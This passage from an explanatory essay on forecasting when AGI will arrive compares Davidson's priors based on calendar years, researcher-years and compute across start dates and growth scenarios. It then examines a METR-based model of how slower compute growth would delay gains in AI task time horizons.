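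The count could also start later than 1956. Davidson tries 2000, about when a computer as powerful as a brain first became affordable, but the surge is a reason to start in 2012. Starting then leaves 14 failed years by the end of 2026, and with f = 1/300 the chance of AGI in the next decade is 10/323, or 3.1%, only slightly above the 2.6% from a 1956 start. The researcher-year figure rises from 5% to 7%, and the compute figure, if compute keeps growing 5x a year, from 12% to 16%. The start date matters more for someone who thinks AGI is easier, because each failed year lowers that person's estimate more. With f = 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises the figure based on calendar years from 7.8% to 14%.

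One argument for the later date is that if no computer before 2012 could have trained a useful deep network, earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard AGI is. But people pick 2012 because they know what deep learning went on to do, and the framework is supposed to exclude that sort of knowledge.

Counting from an early date lowers the forecast much less if each year is weighted by population. People have wanted to automate work since ancient times, so one could start counting in 5000 BC. If every year counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would then fall to 0.2%. But Davidson points out that ancient societies made little technological progress per year. Weighting each year by the population at the time makes the years before 1956 count as only 168 modern years, and raises the chance to 2.9%.

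### When the inputs grow more slowly

Forecasts based on years, researcher-years and compute differ most clearly when growth changes. The table gives the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 for several futures. All the forecasts use f = 1/300 and a start in 1956. The compute forecasts also assume an exchange rate of 5 and a largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, which is what growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would give.

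| Count | What happens from 2027 to 2036 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Makes no difference | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | Headcount stays at its 2026 level | 3.3% |
| Researcher-years | Headcount grows 11% a year | 5.0% |
| Compute | Spending stays flat while chips improve | 3.0% |
| Compute | Largest run reaches Davidson's aggressive path | 4.1% |
| Compute | Largest run grows 2.2x a year | 6.6% |
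| Compute | Largest run grows 5x a year | 12% |

The scenario in the last row can't happen. Ten years at 5x a year would multiply compute by about 10 million, while chips improving at their usual pace would deliver 32 times as much compute per dollar. Spending on the largest run would have to rise 300,000-fold, so a run that cost 1 billion dollars today would cost 300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow within the decade, which makes the 12% an upper limit rather than a forecast.

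On the slower paths of compute growth, the compute count gives a forecast close to the calendar count's. Both counts use the same f, and they diverge only when compute grows much faster than the pace assumed in f. Most of the difference between them therefore comes from how fast compute grows, not from different assumptions about how hard AGI is.

Over longer periods the order can reverse, so that counting researcher-years makes AGI look less likely than counting calendar years. Davidson notes that the number of AI researchers cannot grow 11% a year forever. Once it levels off, each new year adds a smaller percentage to the total researcher-years, and trials become rarer. With yearly trials, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3%. With researcher-year trials, it is 32% in one of his scenarios, where the field grows quickly until 2100 and then stops growing. A forecaster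 who counts effort should therefore expect AGI sooner while the surge lasts, but be much less sure that it will ever arrive if the surge ends first.

### A slowdown forecast that uses measured progress

Davidson says that when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal, and how fast they are moving, extrapolating that is more useful than his framework. METR's time horizon is an attempt at such a measure. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used it to ask what happens if compute slows. Their model, in which the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of the horizon:

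future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI. To project future compute, they took OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, extended the final year's growth rate beyond that, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as before. On this path, compute grows in line with its old trend until about 2028, then more slowly.

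In this forecast, if compute grows more slowly, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. AI that completes a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. AI that does so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach it happen in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028 and every twelve months after that. A goal six doublings away is reached on time, one ten doublings away is two years late, and one fourteen doublings away is four years late. If AGI requires a horizon longer than one month, it would be delayed by more than any milestone in the forecast.

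Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with almost the same recipe but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size was matched to its amount of training data. The results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top, so the researchers consider the test consistent with their theory but not decisive.

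The proportional rule has faced a more serious problem since November 2025. It is based on a horizon that doubled steadily every seven months, but the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, while the largest training runs kept growing at about the same rate. Something other than training compute must have changed the pace. The forecast may still be right that horizon growth will slow, but the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is evidently not fixed.

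The faster pace of one doubling every four months would also remove some of the delay. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a month of work, or roughly 170 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. A model would get there around the middle of 2027, before growth in compute slows under OpenAI's projection. Later milestones would still be delayed.

The main forecast leaves out researchers, but an appendix adds them as a second input to algorithmic progress. If staff growth slows in step with compute growth, the original rule still holds. If only one slows, the result depends on the weight given to each. Weights based on OpenAI's research budget would be two thirds for compute and one third for staff. With those weights, returns to effort of 1, and growth of 1.5 log points a year in compute and 0.85 in staff, halving compute growth would eventually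 cut the horizon's growth to 55% of its old rate, and halving staff growth would cut it to 95%.

The gap is this wide because compute contributes both to the training run itself and to the experiments that improve the training recipe. It would narrow if researchers had the weight implied by payroll in the American research industry. With four fifths of the weight on staff, halving compute growth would reduce progress to 64% of its old rate, and halving staff growth would reduce it to 86%. Neither version accounts for AI systems taking over the research, and the three authors say their forecast holds only until that happens.
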